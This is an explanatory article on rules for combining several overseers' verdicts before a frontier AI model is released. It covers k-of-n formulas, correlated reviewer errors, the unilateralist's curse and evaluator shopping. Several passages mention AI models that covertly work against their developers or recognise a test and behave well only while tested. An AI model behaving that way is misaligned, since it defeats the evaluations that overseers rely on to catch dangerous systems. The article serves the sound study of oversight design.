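# Conjunctive and disjunctive approval among multiple AI overseers

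## What it means for every overseer to approve, or for one to be enough

Conjunctive and disjunctive approval are two rules for combining several overseers' verdicts on one decision. Under conjunctive approval, every overseer must approve before the developer may go ahead, so any one of them can block it. Under disjunctive approval, one overseer's approval is enough, so they can block the developer only if they all refuse. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because government institutes, private auditors and non-profit testing groups now examine the same few companies, and anyone who wants to give their verdicts legal force has to decide how to combine them.

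Suppose a company wants to release a finished frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or close to the best performance of its day. Three reviewers each judge whether it is safe enough. The approval rule matters only if they disagree, in which case the company can release the model if one approval is enough, but not if all three reviewers must approve.

| Verdicts | Conjunctive approval (3-of-3) | 2-of-3 rule | Disjunctive approval (1-of-3) |
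|---|---|---|---|
| Three approve | Release | Release | Release |
| Two approve, one refuses | No release | Release | Release |
| One approves, two refuse | No release | No release | Release |
| Three refuse | No release | No release | No release |

Conjunctive and disjunctive approval are both k-of-n rules, which require at least k approvals from n overseers. Conjunctive approval is n-of-n, and disjunctive approval is 1-of-n. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied these rules for organisations that choose among investment projects. They called an organisation a "hierarchy" if both of two people must accept a project, and a "polyarchy" if either can accept it. They pointed out that a second review is worth having only if the organisation would turn down a project on a split verdict. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a model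 that divides competent reviewers is, on average, worth releasing. The case for conjunctive approval grows as dangerous models become more common, or as the harm from a dangerous model grows relative to the benefit of a safe one.

All this assumes that the reviewers judge the same thing, and often they do not. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside assessors, each of which took a different subject. Apollo Research, for example, looks for models that covertly work against their developers, while Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. Disjunctive approval would make little sense across such specialists, since a good result on one danger is little evidence about another. Conjunctive approval would make sense, but it would add coverage without redundancy, because only one assessor would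 check each danger.

### False approvals and false refusals

A false approval lets through a model that the overseers should have stopped, such as one that turns out after release to help criminals break into hospital networks. Overseers can also stop a model they should have let through, which is a false refusal. For example, reviewers might hold a model back for a year because of a result later traced to a faulty test, and the people who would have used the model go without it during that time.

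Public agencies are held responsible for both errors. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended an older theory of redundancy in government to cover both, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle. In a book on NASA and the US Food and Drug Administration, Heimann wrote that political superiors tell such agencies not to inhibit important technologies, but also expect no major accident on their watch.

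In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) showed that, for reviewers of similar ability, polyarchies, where one approval is enough, accept a larger share of bad projects than hierarchies, where every reviewer must approve, but reject a smaller share of good ones. They call rejecting a good project a "Type I" error and accepting a bad one a "Type II" error, though the labels swap if the analyst presumes that a project is bad. The size of these differences depends on how often each reviewer errs and how often they err together.

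A company that decides not to release a frontier model may still use it internally, whereas a firm that rejects an investment project does not go on to run it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Correctly refusing public release can therefore leave much of the danger in place, so an approval rule has to specify whether it governs training, internal use or public release.

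### Approving and blocking are mirror images

If every overseer must approve, any one of them can block the developer. More generally, under a k-of-n rule, which requires k approvals from n overseers, n − k + 1 refusals stop the developer: one under 3-of-3, two under 2-of-3, and three under 1-of-3. Calling a rule "strict" therefore means little without saying which action it restricts.

If a law lets any one of three agencies order a model off the market, the power to halt is disjunctive, because one order is enough. The developer, however, needs conjunctive approval to keep the model on the market, because all three agencies must continue to consent. If legislators amended the law so that all three had to sign a withdrawal order, a single reluctant agency could keep a dangerous model in service, even though requiring unanimity sounds cautious.

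*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the step happens too often, even if their estimates of its value are unbiased on average. The actor with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate tends to rise with the number of actors. Where any one actor can instead block a joint step, the lowest estimate decides. The paper treats this case as "formally equivalent", except that the step happens too rarely. Its example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If AI overseers each vote on their own estimate, the most lenient overseer therefore decides under disjunctive approval, and the most severe decides under conjunctive approval.

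Describing required approvals as components in series can be confusing, because series systems are known for being fragile, and here only the release is fragile. Three required approvals give a release three points at which it can fail, but they are also three redundant barriers against an unsafe model, and any one that holds is enough to keep it off the market. Two valves in series on a water pipe work the same way. Either one can stop the flow, so no water gets through if one sticks shut. If the valves are on parallel branches instead, as when one approval is enough, either one can let water through, so the flow can't be shut off if one sticks open.

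Whether an arrangement is "reliable" thus depends on what it is meant to do. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) listed confusing reliability with safety among the limitations of two prominent approaches to accidents in organisations. Redundancy also helps only if the barriers do not all fail for the same reason. Overseers who rely on the same tests, data, funding or assumptions may all make the same error, and requiring more approvals will not catch it.

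Three compulsory reviews can run one after another or all at once, even though the term "in series" suggests a sequence. If the reviewers judge independently, the outcome is the same either way, but sequential reviews take as long as all three combined, while simultaneous reviews take only as long as the slowest.

### How many, who picks them, and whether they can stop anything

Debates about outside oversight of AI often conflate three questions: how many overseers must approve, who picks them, and whether a review can stop anything or only provide information. The answers vary independently. A law that requires approval from three auditors but lets the developer choose them could easily stop fewer dangerous models than a law that requires approval from one auditor chosen by a public agency. The second arrangement is a case of assignment, in which someone other than the developer chooses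 the overseer.

Developers currently do most of the choosing when outside assessors are brought in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its member firms as engaging them "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The resulting reviews mostly inform decisions. OpenAI presents third-party evaluations as additional evidence for claims about its models' capabilities and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR now has employee-like access at the company and will publish the results of its risk assessments. The terms that Apollo Research announced for its work at OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI still decides whether to release a model, so the number of outside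 approvals required, k in k-of-n terms, is zero.

The companies have also held back models themselves. OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model in September 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a model and limits on employees' use of it (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but argued that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process.

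A review can affect a release even when the reviewer has no veto. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to pre-release tests by UK and US government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. The institutes' influence in those cases depended on the developers' willingness to act on the findings.

### Why "a licensed auditor" means any licensed auditor

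A law can make several steps compulsory and still let one overseer's approval be enough within a step. Suppose a law requires a government test, a security certificate and an audit by a licensed auditor before a developer releases a model. Approval is conjunctive across the three steps. But if ten firms hold licences and the developer may use any of them, the audit step is disjunctive, and one firm's approval is enough even if the other nine consider the model unsafe. Licensing an eleventh firm may make the step easier to pass, even though it looks like more oversight.

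How much easier approval becomes when a developer chooses its reviewing firm depends on what the developer can do with that choice. If it can try another firm after a refusal, or can find out beforehand which firm is lenient, the step works as a 1-of-10 rule. If it must commit to one firm without knowing how that firm will judge, and a refusal is binding, the step amounts to a single review. Assigning the firm removes the developer's choice. The same reasoning applies to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or their systems.

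Sah and Stiglitz considered such mixtures and found that, if costs depend only on the number of reviewers, dividing a very large polyarchy into two or more smaller ones and requiring approval from each is better than keeping it whole. For auditors, that would mean splitting a large pool in two and requiring one signature from each half.

### Shopping, regulatory arbitrage and the race to the bottom

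Shopping means choosing, trying or switching overseers to get a favourable verdict. For example, a developer is shopping if it senses that its auditor has doubts, ends the contract before the report and hires a firm with gentler tests. The practice is called forum shopping for courts and regulators, opinion shopping for company auditors, ratings shopping for credit raters and evaluator shopping for those who test AI. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement that would prevent companies from "shopping for favorable auditors". Shopping can work even when every auditor is honest. Ten honest firms' estimates will differ somewhat by chance, and a developer that can find the most generous firm benefits from the highest of the ten.

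Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that it falls under more lenient rules. For example, a developer might launch its model from a country that requires no test before release. Conjunctive approval by a fixed set of overseers stops a developer from choosing a more lenient overseer, but it does not prevent regulatory arbitrage and may even encourage it.

In a race to the bottom, overseers lower their standards to attract or keep those they oversee. *Would more model evals teams be good*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could happen in AI. If companies need a certificate from some government-approved evaluator, the more lenient evaluators may win market share, which gives the rest a reason to lower their standards too. The post offers no evidence that this has happened. Shopping can also go on for years without any overseer changing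 its standards, so evidence of shopping is not enough to show a race to the bottom.

### Where the evidence comes from

A proper comparison of approval rules would need many binding verdicts under different rules, and some way of learning later which verdicts were wrong. Frontier AI offers little of either. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation with outsiders. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that they usually worked under confidential contracts and produced one-off assessments. The deeper reviews of autumn 2026 have barely begun. Brundage and colleagues drew lessons from food safety, aviation, computer security testing and financial auditing. Most of the evidence on approval rules also comes from older fields, including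 company audits, credit ratings, banking, research ethics and product certification.

That evidence varies in kind and quality. Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions about errors and incentives, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments with assigned auditors or double checks come closest to isolating a cause, but only in the setting where they were run. Statistical studies cover far more firms, but the firms have usually chosen their own overseers, so differences in how severe the verdicts are may reflect the firms as much as the overseers. Case records from ethics boards, device certifiers and NASA show in detail how a rule works in practice, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails, because investigators mostly write up failures. The evidence on AI itself consists largely of companies' agreements with evaluators and the texts of laws and bills, which set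 out rules whose effects nobody has yet measured.

Applying results from the older fields to AI needs some care. A financial auditor applies long-established standards to accounts for a year that is already over, whereas an AI developer keeps changing its system after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an initially accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

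## Models of honest overseers who make mistakes

Honest, hard-working overseers will still approve some dangerous models and refuse some safe ones, and the approval rule determines how often one overseer's mistake becomes the final decision. Sah and Stiglitz worked out the formulas for investment projects in the 1980s. They also apply to AI models, although nobody yet has good numbers to put into them.

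Sah and Stiglitz start with a pool of projects, some good and some bad. Each reviewer is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one, but can get either wrong. All reviewers are equally able, pass on only a yes or a no, and err independently of one another on any given project. The 1985 paper also covers committees, which use a k-of-n rule and have all n members review every project. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses them in more depth. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as an n-of-n committee, and a polyarchy accepts the same projects as a 1-of-n committee, but both save work by reviewing each project in sequence and stopping once the outcome is certain.

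### How one reviewer's errors become a panel's

Let p be the probability that one reviewer approves a given kind of AI model. The probability that n independent reviewers all approve is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. That is the chance of release under conjunctive approval. The reviewers all refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of release under disjunctive approval is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Under a k-of-n rule, it is the chance of exactly k approvals, plus the chance of exactly k + 1, and so on up to n:

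P(at least k of n approve) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n.

To illustrate how the rules differ, suppose that three reviewers each approve a dangerous model with probability 0.10 and a safe one with probability 0.80.

| Rule | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of approving a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.100 | 0.800 |
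| Conjunctive (3-of-3) | 0.10³ = 0.001 | 0.80³ = 0.512 |
| 2-of-3 | 3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028 | 3 × 0.80² × 0.20 + 0.80³ = 0.896 |
| Disjunctive (1-of-3) | 1 − 0.90³ = 0.271 | 1 − 0.20³ = 0.992 |

Conjunctive approval lets through one in a thousand dangerous models but holds back almost half of the safe ones. Disjunctive approval lets through more than a quarter of dangerous models but holds back fewer than 1% of safe ones. Only the 2-of-3 rule makes both errors less often than a single reviewer does.

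The contrast grows with the size of the panel. With ten such reviewers, conjunctive approval passes only 11% of safe models and disjunctive approval passes 65% of dangerous ones, whereas a 5-of-10 rule passes 99% of safe models and 0.2% of dangerous ones. Sah and Stiglitz note that a large enough committee will almost always be right if the share of approvals it requires lies between one reviewer's probability of approving a dangerous model and that of approving a safe one, here 10% and 80%. Conjunctive approval requires 100%, and disjunctive approval requires a share that shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* likewise concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

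Mixed structures can also improve on a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz describe a polyarchy made up of hierarchies, in which a project needs approval from everyone in at least one hierarchy. If four of the reviewers above work in two pairs, and a model needs approval from both members of at least one pair, 87% of safe models and 2% of dangerous ones get through.

In this theory, only cost prevents an organisation from adding reviewers until its decisions are almost perfect. The cost depends on the approval rule as well as the number of reviewers, because a sequential review stops at the first refusal under conjunctive approval and at the first approval under disjunctive approval. In the example with three reviewers, a safe model goes through an average of 2.4 reviews under conjunctive approval and 1.2 under disjunctive approval. For dangerous models, the averages are 1.1 and 2.7. If most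 models are safe, sequential conjunctive approval therefore requires about twice as many reviews as sequential disjunctive approval.

### How much worse a false approval has to be

To find out when conjunctive approval is worth its false refusals, let d be the share of models that are dangerous, A the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false refusal. Moving from disjunctive to conjunctive approval stops a further 0.271 − 0.001 = 0.270 of dangerous models, but also a further 0.992 − 0.512 = 0.480 of safe ones. Conjunctive approval is therefore better if

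d × A × 0.270 > (1 − d) × R × 0.480

or, after rearranging,

[d / (1 − d)] × (A / R) > 0.480 / 0.270 ≈ 1.78

The first factor is the prior odds of danger, the odds that a model is dangerous before anyone has reviewed it. The second is how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. If 1% of models are dangerous, the odds are 1 to 99, and a false approval must be about 176 times as bad as a false refusal before conjunctive approval is the better of the two rules. If 10% are dangerous, 16 times as bad is enough.

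The threshold is the same for two reviewers as for three. Conjunctive and disjunctive approval give different results only when the reviewers disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p) with two reviewers and 3p(1 − p) with three. In both cases, the ratio of this probability for safe models to that for dangerous models is 0.16 to 0.09, but the ratio changes with four or more reviewers.

In a 1984 paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986, Sah and Stiglitz considered the case where good and bad projects are equally common and equally important. They found that polyarchy does better if a reviewer's probabilities of approving a good project and a bad one add up to less than one. In the example they add up to 0.90, so disjunctive approval would do better. Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be the more plausible ones in economic life. But in the general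 version, they assume that a project's chance of approval rises with its profit, so the worst projects are the least likely to be approved. This assumption may fail for AI, because a model that can recognise a test and behave well during it could be both unusually dangerous and unusually likely to be approved.

The threshold of 1.78 also applies only to a choice between the two extreme rules. If the 2-of-3 rule is also an option, disjunctive approval is best when the prior odds times the cost ratio is below about 0.40, the 2-of-3 rule is best between about 0.40 and 14.2, and conjunctive approval is best above 14.2. If 1% of models are dangerous, these limits correspond to cost ratios of about 39 and 1,400. At a cost ratio of 176, where the two extreme rules do equally well, the expected cost of errors under the 2-of-3 rule is less than a third of theirs.

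*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explains the best rule as the smallest number of approvals at which a project is, on average, worth accepting. In the example, each approval divides the odds of danger by 8 (0.80/0.10), and each refusal multiplies them by 4.5 (0.90/0.20). Starting from 1 to 99, two approvals and a refusal bring the odds to about 1 to 1,400, and one approval and two refusals bring them to about 1 to 39. The best rule therefore changes when a false approval is about 39 or 1,400 times as bad as a false refusal. Even a model that all three reviewers refuse is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, because dangerous models are rare to begin with. Refusing it is still right if a false approval is appreciably worse than a false refusal.

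After three approvals, the odds that approval is a mistake are about 1 to 51,000. If a false approval does more than 51,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, the best policy is to release nothing, even if all three overseers approve. Sah and Stiglitz exclude such cases by assuming that some acceptance rule is profitable. Anyone who believes that a frontier model could cause an irreversible catastrophe can't make that assumption without defending it.

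Adding overseers makes unanimity harder to justify. Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. With five reviewers like those in the example and 1% of models dangerous, unanimity is the best k-of-n rule only if a false approval is at least about 90,000 times as harmful as a false refusal, compared with 1,400 times for three reviewers. A government that creates a new AI agency and gives it a veto alongside the existing ones may therefore tighten the rule far more than it intends.

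### When reviewers make the same mistake

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewers err independently, which is why conjunctive approval looks so safe. Suppose instead that 20% of the time all three give one common verdict, perhaps because they ran the same test, and that this verdict is as reliable as a single reviewer's. The rest of the time they judge independently. The chance that they all approve a dangerous model is then 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.0208, about 21 times the 0.001 chance under full independence.

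| Rule | Dangerous model, independent errors | Dangerous model, some shared error | Safe model, independent errors | Safe model, some shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.512 | 0.570 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.896 | 0.877 |
| Disjunctive | 0.271 | 0.237 | 0.992 | 0.954 |

Shared error increases the mistakes that each extreme rule is best at preventing. False approvals rise under conjunctive approval, and false refusals under disjunctive approval rise from 0.8% to 4.6% of safe models. The threshold of 1.78 does not change, because all three rules give the same outcome when the reviewers share a verdict. Unanimous approval becomes much weaker evidence of safety, since three approvals divide the odds of danger by about 27, compared with 512 when the reviewers were independent.

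Adding reviewers of the same kind hardly reduces false approvals. If reviewers share a verdict 20% of the time, going from three reviewers to ten under conjunctive approval lowers the share of dangerous models approved only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while the share of safe models approved falls to 25%. Replacing one of the three reviewers with one who uses a different test, and whose errors are independent of the other two, helps far more. Even if those two still share a verdict 20% of the time, false approvals fall to 0.28%, and 54% of safe models are still approved.

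Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, prove a general version of this for AI systems that audit other AI systems. They borrow reliability engineering's "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In their model, something the auditors share, such as the underlying language model or the testing tools, makes them all miss a fault with probability γ. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability q. With k auditors, the fault escapes with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ, which never falls below γ no matter how many auditors are added. This limit does not apply to an auditor that shares none of these components.

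Reviewers with nothing obvious in common can still fail on the same cases, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed such results to some inputs being hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast-cancer screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. Combining human and automated reviewers may therefore reduce shared error without eliminating it.

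Overseers may also share their evidence, for instance if they all rely on a safety report that the developer wrote. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that if all the voters see the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches only the probability that this evidence is not misleading. *Jury theorems*, a survey chapter, goes further and says that the idea that huge groups are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications.

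Researchers have begun to measure how much AI evaluators' errors overlap. A common method, taken from survey sampling, treats n judges whose errors have average correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this method to nine language models from seven families, which classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and found that they were equivalent to about two independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges of product data were equivalent to about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt, but much less than an independent judge would have. Kim and colleagues found that errors were substantially dependent across more than 350 language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*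 (2026) concludes from their work that using a different provider or architecture does not guarantee independent failures.

These measurements come from ordinary labelling tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to tests for dangerous capabilities. Effective votes are also a poor guide to conjunctive approval, because the formula describes the average of many verdicts, whereas a false approval under unanimity requires every reviewer to be wrong at once. By this formula, the three reviewers with some shared error still count as 2.1 independent ones, but their unanimous false approvals rose about twentyfold. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a proof that how often all judges are wrong together cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs of them. Anyone designing a conjunctive rule would need to measure that rate directly.

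### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues give another argument against disjunctive approval. In their model, each well-meaning actor's estimate of a step's value equals the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive takes the step. Suppose that releasing a model would do one unit of harm, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. A single actor mistakes the release for a benefit about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. These figures follow from the same disjunctive formula, with p derived from the size of the harm and the spread of the estimates. By symmetry, they also give the chance that at least one of several veto-holders blocks a release worth one unit of benefit.

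They propose three remedies. The actors can pool their data and reasoning before deciding, although this takes time, may spread dangerous information and does not always end in agreement. Sah adds that communication can contaminate people's judgements, so overseers who confer before voting may replace independent errors with shared ones. Each actor can also set a stricter standard. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, each of two actors should proceed only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54 units, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Finally, the actors can defer to a group decision even if they disagree with it, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority vote follows the middle estimate, so one extreme estimate cannot decide the outcome. In the paper's five-actor example, majority voting produces results close to those of actors who know the true value.

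One objection is that sensible actors would allow for the curse. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, builds on work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to show that acting on one's own impression alone is not generally an equilibrium. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and the others' restraint is a reason to doubt a favourable impression. In the post's equilibrium, actors with a favourable impression go ahead only some of the time, and the chance of a harmful step need not approach certainty as the group grows. That chance may still be high, and the post finds that a majority vote does far better. Sah and Stiglitz had already found that reviewers who adjust to the rule use a stricter standard in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy.

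The same reasoning can weaken conjunctive approval. A refusal matters only if both of the other reviewers approve, so a reviewer in the original example with one bad test result can infer that, if the vote counts, the other two had good results. Unless the prior odds times the cost ratio exceed 14.2, the combined evidence favours release, and the reviewer has an honest reason to approve despite the bad result. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers like these would follow their own evidence under any rule, but they did not consider reviewers who approve regardless of their evidence. Laboratory evidence suggests that people do reason strategically to some extent. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that individuals in experimental juries responded to the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, though the theory predicted the juries' decisions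 less well.

Others object that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, lists people who defied prevailing opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that pressure to conform is already strong. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which most of his peers would presumably have opposed. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse could have been useful in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Sah gives related examples from innovation. Xerox saw a market for photocopying when almost every other major office-equipment company did not, and two journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial options before one of them accepted it. A second chance was valuable in these cases partly because a failed copier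 or a weak paper does limited damage. Sah's examples support disjunctive approval for most new ideas, but provide little evidence about products that could cause widespread harm.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because the later stages exist to find dangers. Early reviewers can be lenient if later ones can still refuse. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

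### What the formulas take as given

In these models, nobody picks the reviewers or bargains with them, and reviewers work just as hard when someone else is also checking. Sah and Stiglitz deliberately left incentives out to show that organisations would differ in performance even without them. A reviewer's chances of error stay the same whoever pays for the review, and nobody revises and resubmits a refused project.

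Sah and Stiglitz also asked how an approval rule affects the projects that people propose. If inventors gain mainly from having their projects accepted, they will invent what they expect to pass. In that case, Sah and Stiglitz found, a polyarchy attracts more good projects than a hierarchy if reviewers are strict and discerning and inventors also gain enough from projects that fail. Otherwise the hierarchy may attract more. An approval rule for AI could likewise change the share of models submitted for review that are dangerous. The cost threshold treats that share as fixed.

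The reviewers' error rates may depend on the approval rule too. A reviewer who knows that two others must also approve may check less carefully, and a developer who needs only one approval has a reason to look for the reviewer most likely to give it.

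## Models of developers who choose and overseers who respond

Suppose that three reviewers err independently and would pass a dangerous model with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. Lenient reviewers usually pass more safe models too, so suppose that the same three would pass a safe model with probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. Even if their standards never change, the share of dangerous models that get through depends heavily on who chooses the reviewer and what the developer may do after a refusal.

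| Arrangement | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of approving a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to one reviewer | (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Developer picks the most lenient | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Developer tries each until one approves | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.40 | 0.99 |
| All three must approve | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0015 | 0.43 |

Letting the developer pick its reviewer doubles false approvals compared with random assignment, and letting it keep trying others after each refusal raises them to 40% of dangerous models. Even a developer that does not know which reviewer is lenient gets 28% of dangerous models approved if it starts with a random reviewer and may try one other after a refusal.

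Licensing a fourth reviewer who passes half of all dangerous models would raise the false approval rate from 40% to 70% if developers can keep trying reviewers until one approves, and from 15% to 24% if reviewers are assigned at random. Under conjunctive approval, where every reviewer must approve, adding the fourth reviewer would halve the rate.

An outsider may be unable to tell whether a developer is shopping for approval or seeking a justified second opinion on a safe model. If 1% of models are dangerous, unlimited retries do more harm than random assignment when a false approval is more than about 89 times as bad as a false refusal.

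### Picking the best of several honest verdicts

Economists have studied this kind of choice mainly in credit ratings, which grade bonds and similar investments by how likely they are to be repaid. In a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp, each rating agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast, but the issuer, the firm selling the investment, collects several ratings and publishes only those it likes. Investors take the published ratings at face value. According to Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, the selection does more damage in this model when the agencies make more mistakes.

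As in the unilateralist's curse, the most favourable of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of three ratings is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the best of ten by 1.54. This bias is proportional to the size of the errors, so developers have most to gain from shopping among overseers when tests are new and reviewers' results vary widely.

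Investors who knew how many ratings the issuer had sought could correct for the bias. Farhi and colleagues mention a related model, by Sangiorgi and colleagues, in which more sophisticated buyers take into account that a published rating is probably one of the luckier ones. A legal approval leaves less room for such corrections, because the developer can release the AI model however sceptical others are.

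### Inflating verdicts to win business

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, allow rating agencies to lie. An agency posts a fee and then studies an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. It receives an informative but imperfect private signal and proposes a rating to the issuer, who pays only if it wants the rating published. A bad rating would lower the price, so the issuer never buys one, and the agency earns its fee only by reporting "good". If the investment later defaults, investors learn whether the agency hid a bad signal and, if it did, ignore its ratings from then on.

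The agency therefore inflates a rating if

fee > (chance that an investment with a bad signal defaults) × (value of the agency's future business)

For example, if the future business is worth $20 million and the chance of default is 5%, any fee above $1 million makes lying profitable.

Some investors in this model are trusting, while the rest understand the agency's incentives but cannot see its signal. Trusting investors make a good rating valuable, so agencies are most likely to inflate ratings when there are many such investors and defaults are rare, as in a boom. Issuers who bring more business also get more generous ratings. The same could happen in AI, where a reviewer of frontier models has only a few possible clients. Better tests make a favourable verdict more valuable, but they also make a false one more likely to be exposed. When agencies inflate ratings, the market works less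 well than it would with no ratings.

Competition between two rating agencies does harm mainly by letting issuers shop for ratings. If the agencies are honest but disagree, the issuer can publish the good rating and hide the bad one, which wastes the extra information. Bolton and colleagues found that one honest agency does better than two, but that two honest agencies do better than one that inflates. Competition does not necessarily make agencies inflate more. A second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, which limits the fee for inflating it, although each agency also has less future business to lose. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency's reputation is worth what it can earn later, one agency and two inflate under the same conditions, so competition never helps.

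Bolton and colleagues found that if issuers have to buy ratings from both agencies, neither agency has a reason to lie, issuers can no longer shop for favorable ratings, and investors see all the available information. Both reviews are compulsory, but neither agency has a veto, because investors weigh the two ratings themselves. The result therefore supports taking the choice of reviewer away from the developer, however many approvals the law requires. It depends on issuers being unable to replace a strict agency later.

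Another remedy is to pay reviewers in advance. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three main credit rating agencies that issuers would pay before the initial analysis. In the model, advance payment stops agencies from inflating ratings but still lets issuers suppress bad ones, so regulators would also have to require publication of every rating an issuer has paid for. If careful work takes effort and nobody can check it, an agency paid in advance also has no reason to make its ratings more accurate than a coin toss, and issuers who foresee this do not hire it. Bolton and colleagues conclude that someone would have to oversee the agencies' methods.

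Reviewers may try to attract developers even when developers don't pay them. Reilly and Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling*, argue that some judges want more cases, for reasons such as prestige or re-election, and have an incentive to favour plaintiffs because plaintiffs choose the court. A non-profit evaluator that takes no payment but needs access to unreleased models for its research could similarly be tempted to favour the developers who provide it.

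### Choosing a reviewer whom others believe

A developer that wants to persuade customers has to weigh a reviewer's leniency against its credibility, because customers may ignore approval from the most lenient reviewer. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies this tradeoff for sponsors who use a certifier to convince potential users of the worth of an idea or product. Certifiers in the model differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor relative to their concern for quality.

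Suppose that, in the opening example with three reviewers, 20% of models are dangerous, and that customers understand each reviewer's record and buy a model only if its chance of being dangerous is below 5%. Approval by the most lenient reviewer leaves a 7.7% chance of danger, which is too high, while approval by the middle one leaves 3%. The developer therefore chooses the middle reviewer. If 30% of models were dangerous, only the strictest reviewer's approval would persuade customers, and if 10% were, the most lenient reviewer's approval would be enough.

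On this account, private choice can work quite well. Lerner and Tirole found that regulation cannot improve on private choice for mildly attractive technical standards, and that partial regulation makes outcomes worse for attractive ones. In their model, users choose whether to adopt a standard, but a dangerous AI model can also harm people who never chose to use it.

A law can also weaken the incentive to choose a credible reviewer. If any licensed auditor's certificate satisfies the law, a developer that wants only permission to release has no reason to pay for a more convincing certificate. Bolton and colleagues make a related point about finance, where rules restricting fund managers to highly rated investments may encourage them to take ratings at face value.

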